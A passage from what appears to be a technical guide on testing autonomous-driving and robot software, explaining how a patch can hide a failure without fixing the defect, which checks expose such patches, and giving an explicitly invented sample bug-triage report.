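A repair can also prevent a failure without confirming that the failure was a bug. In DriveFuzz's bug 14, Autoware does not try to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. If someone added an evasive manoeuvre and the collision no longer happened, the rerun would show that the manoeuvre prevents the collision, but not that Autoware was supposed to have that feature.

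### How a patch can hide a symptom

A patch can remove every collision in a group without correcting the defect, for example by making the car stop too readily. The immobility check may catch such a patch, but others are harder to detect.

*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) contains 33 real defects from a navigation system for mobile robots and judges each repair by running the robot in a simulator. To test this method, for 11 of the defects Tuzikov wrote patches that suppressed the failure without repairing the defect. The benchmark accepted all 11, and all 162 individual checks passed.

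In one case, the robot's software could crash if a user changed a certain setting to zero, because it later divided by that value. The proper repair replaces zero with a safe value. The false repair accepts new values and reports success, but stores them where nothing reads them. This prevents the crash, but the software also ignores legitimate changes to the setting. In the test, this did not visibly change the robot's path.

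The original rule checked whether each run fell within fixed limits. Tuzikov got somewhat better results from the same data by comparing the spread of measurements over several runs with the spread for the proper repair. This test rejected four of the 11 false patches and none of five correct ones. A stricter setting rejected seven false patches, but also one correct patch. The remaining false patches passed because the recorded data did not include the internal values that would have exposed them.

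These patches were written to deceive the checks, so the result does not mean that most accepted repairs are false. When three AI models tried to repair all 33 defects, none of their 99 patches removed a failure by breaking behaviour that the benchmark also checked. The test could not detect damage to behaviour outside those checks.

Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign routine can remove that wall. In one failing scenario from SafePlanner, a lane change failed after the front of the car had crossed the stop line. Apollo planned a new route and switched to ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again.

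After the repair, the car changed lanes successfully. The paper does not describe the patch's code. If the patch corrected only the lane change, the car would no longer need a new route in this scenario, but the faulty stop-sign logic would remain. Anything else that triggered a new route at the same point could trap the car again. A tester can check whether the faulty logic remains by forcing Apollo to plan a new route just after the car crosses the line.

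Four checks make it harder to mistake a hidden symptom for a repair:

- Rerun every failure in the group, including those that other oracles reported.
- Run control scenarios in which the correct behaviour is known. After a change that makes the car brake less readily, for example, include pedestrians for whom it must still stop.
- Check the internal value named in the diagnosis. If perception was missing a pedestrian, it should now report one.
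- Remove the patch and confirm that the failure returns.

Intermittent failures need more reruns after a repair, just as they do before one. If a failure occurs in 30% of runs, three reruns will all pass 34% of the time even if the patch does nothing.

### A sample report

The following invented report uses the decision sheet for city driving. It counts a run once, even if several oracles reported it.

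| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 |
| Runs with an oracle report | 62 |
| Runs with only false alarms | 4 |
| **Failures** | **58** |
| Failures for which another road user was responsible | 9 |
| Failures caused by the simulator or set-up | 5 |
| Failures with no established cause | 10 |
| Failures with a suspected cause in the driving system | 34 |
| **Groups among these 34 failures** | **6** |
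| **Suspected causes** | **4** |
| **Bugs confirmed by repair** | **2, accounting for 25 failures** |

The decision sheet requires a successful repair before a tester can call something a bug. Two of the causes have no successful repair, so their failures remain undecided, which brings the undecided total to 19.

| Suspected cause | Failures | Groups | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner checks only its own lane | 15 collisions | Vans at junctions; cyclists at roundabouts | No failures in 45 reruns after repair; control scenarios passed; failures returned without the patch | Confirmed bug |
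| Look-ahead distance too large | 4 collisions, 6 line crossings | Fences hit in right turns; lines crossed in right turns | No failures in 30 reruns after repair; control scenarios passed; failures returned without the patch | Confirmed bug |
| Perception loses pedestrians in rain | 5 collisions | Pedestrians crossing in rain | Recurs; recordings support the explanation; developers agree; no repair yet | Undecided |
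| Planner treats a lorry beside the lane as blocking it | 4 halts | Halts beside parked lorries | Recurs; recordings support the explanation; no reply from developers | Undecided |
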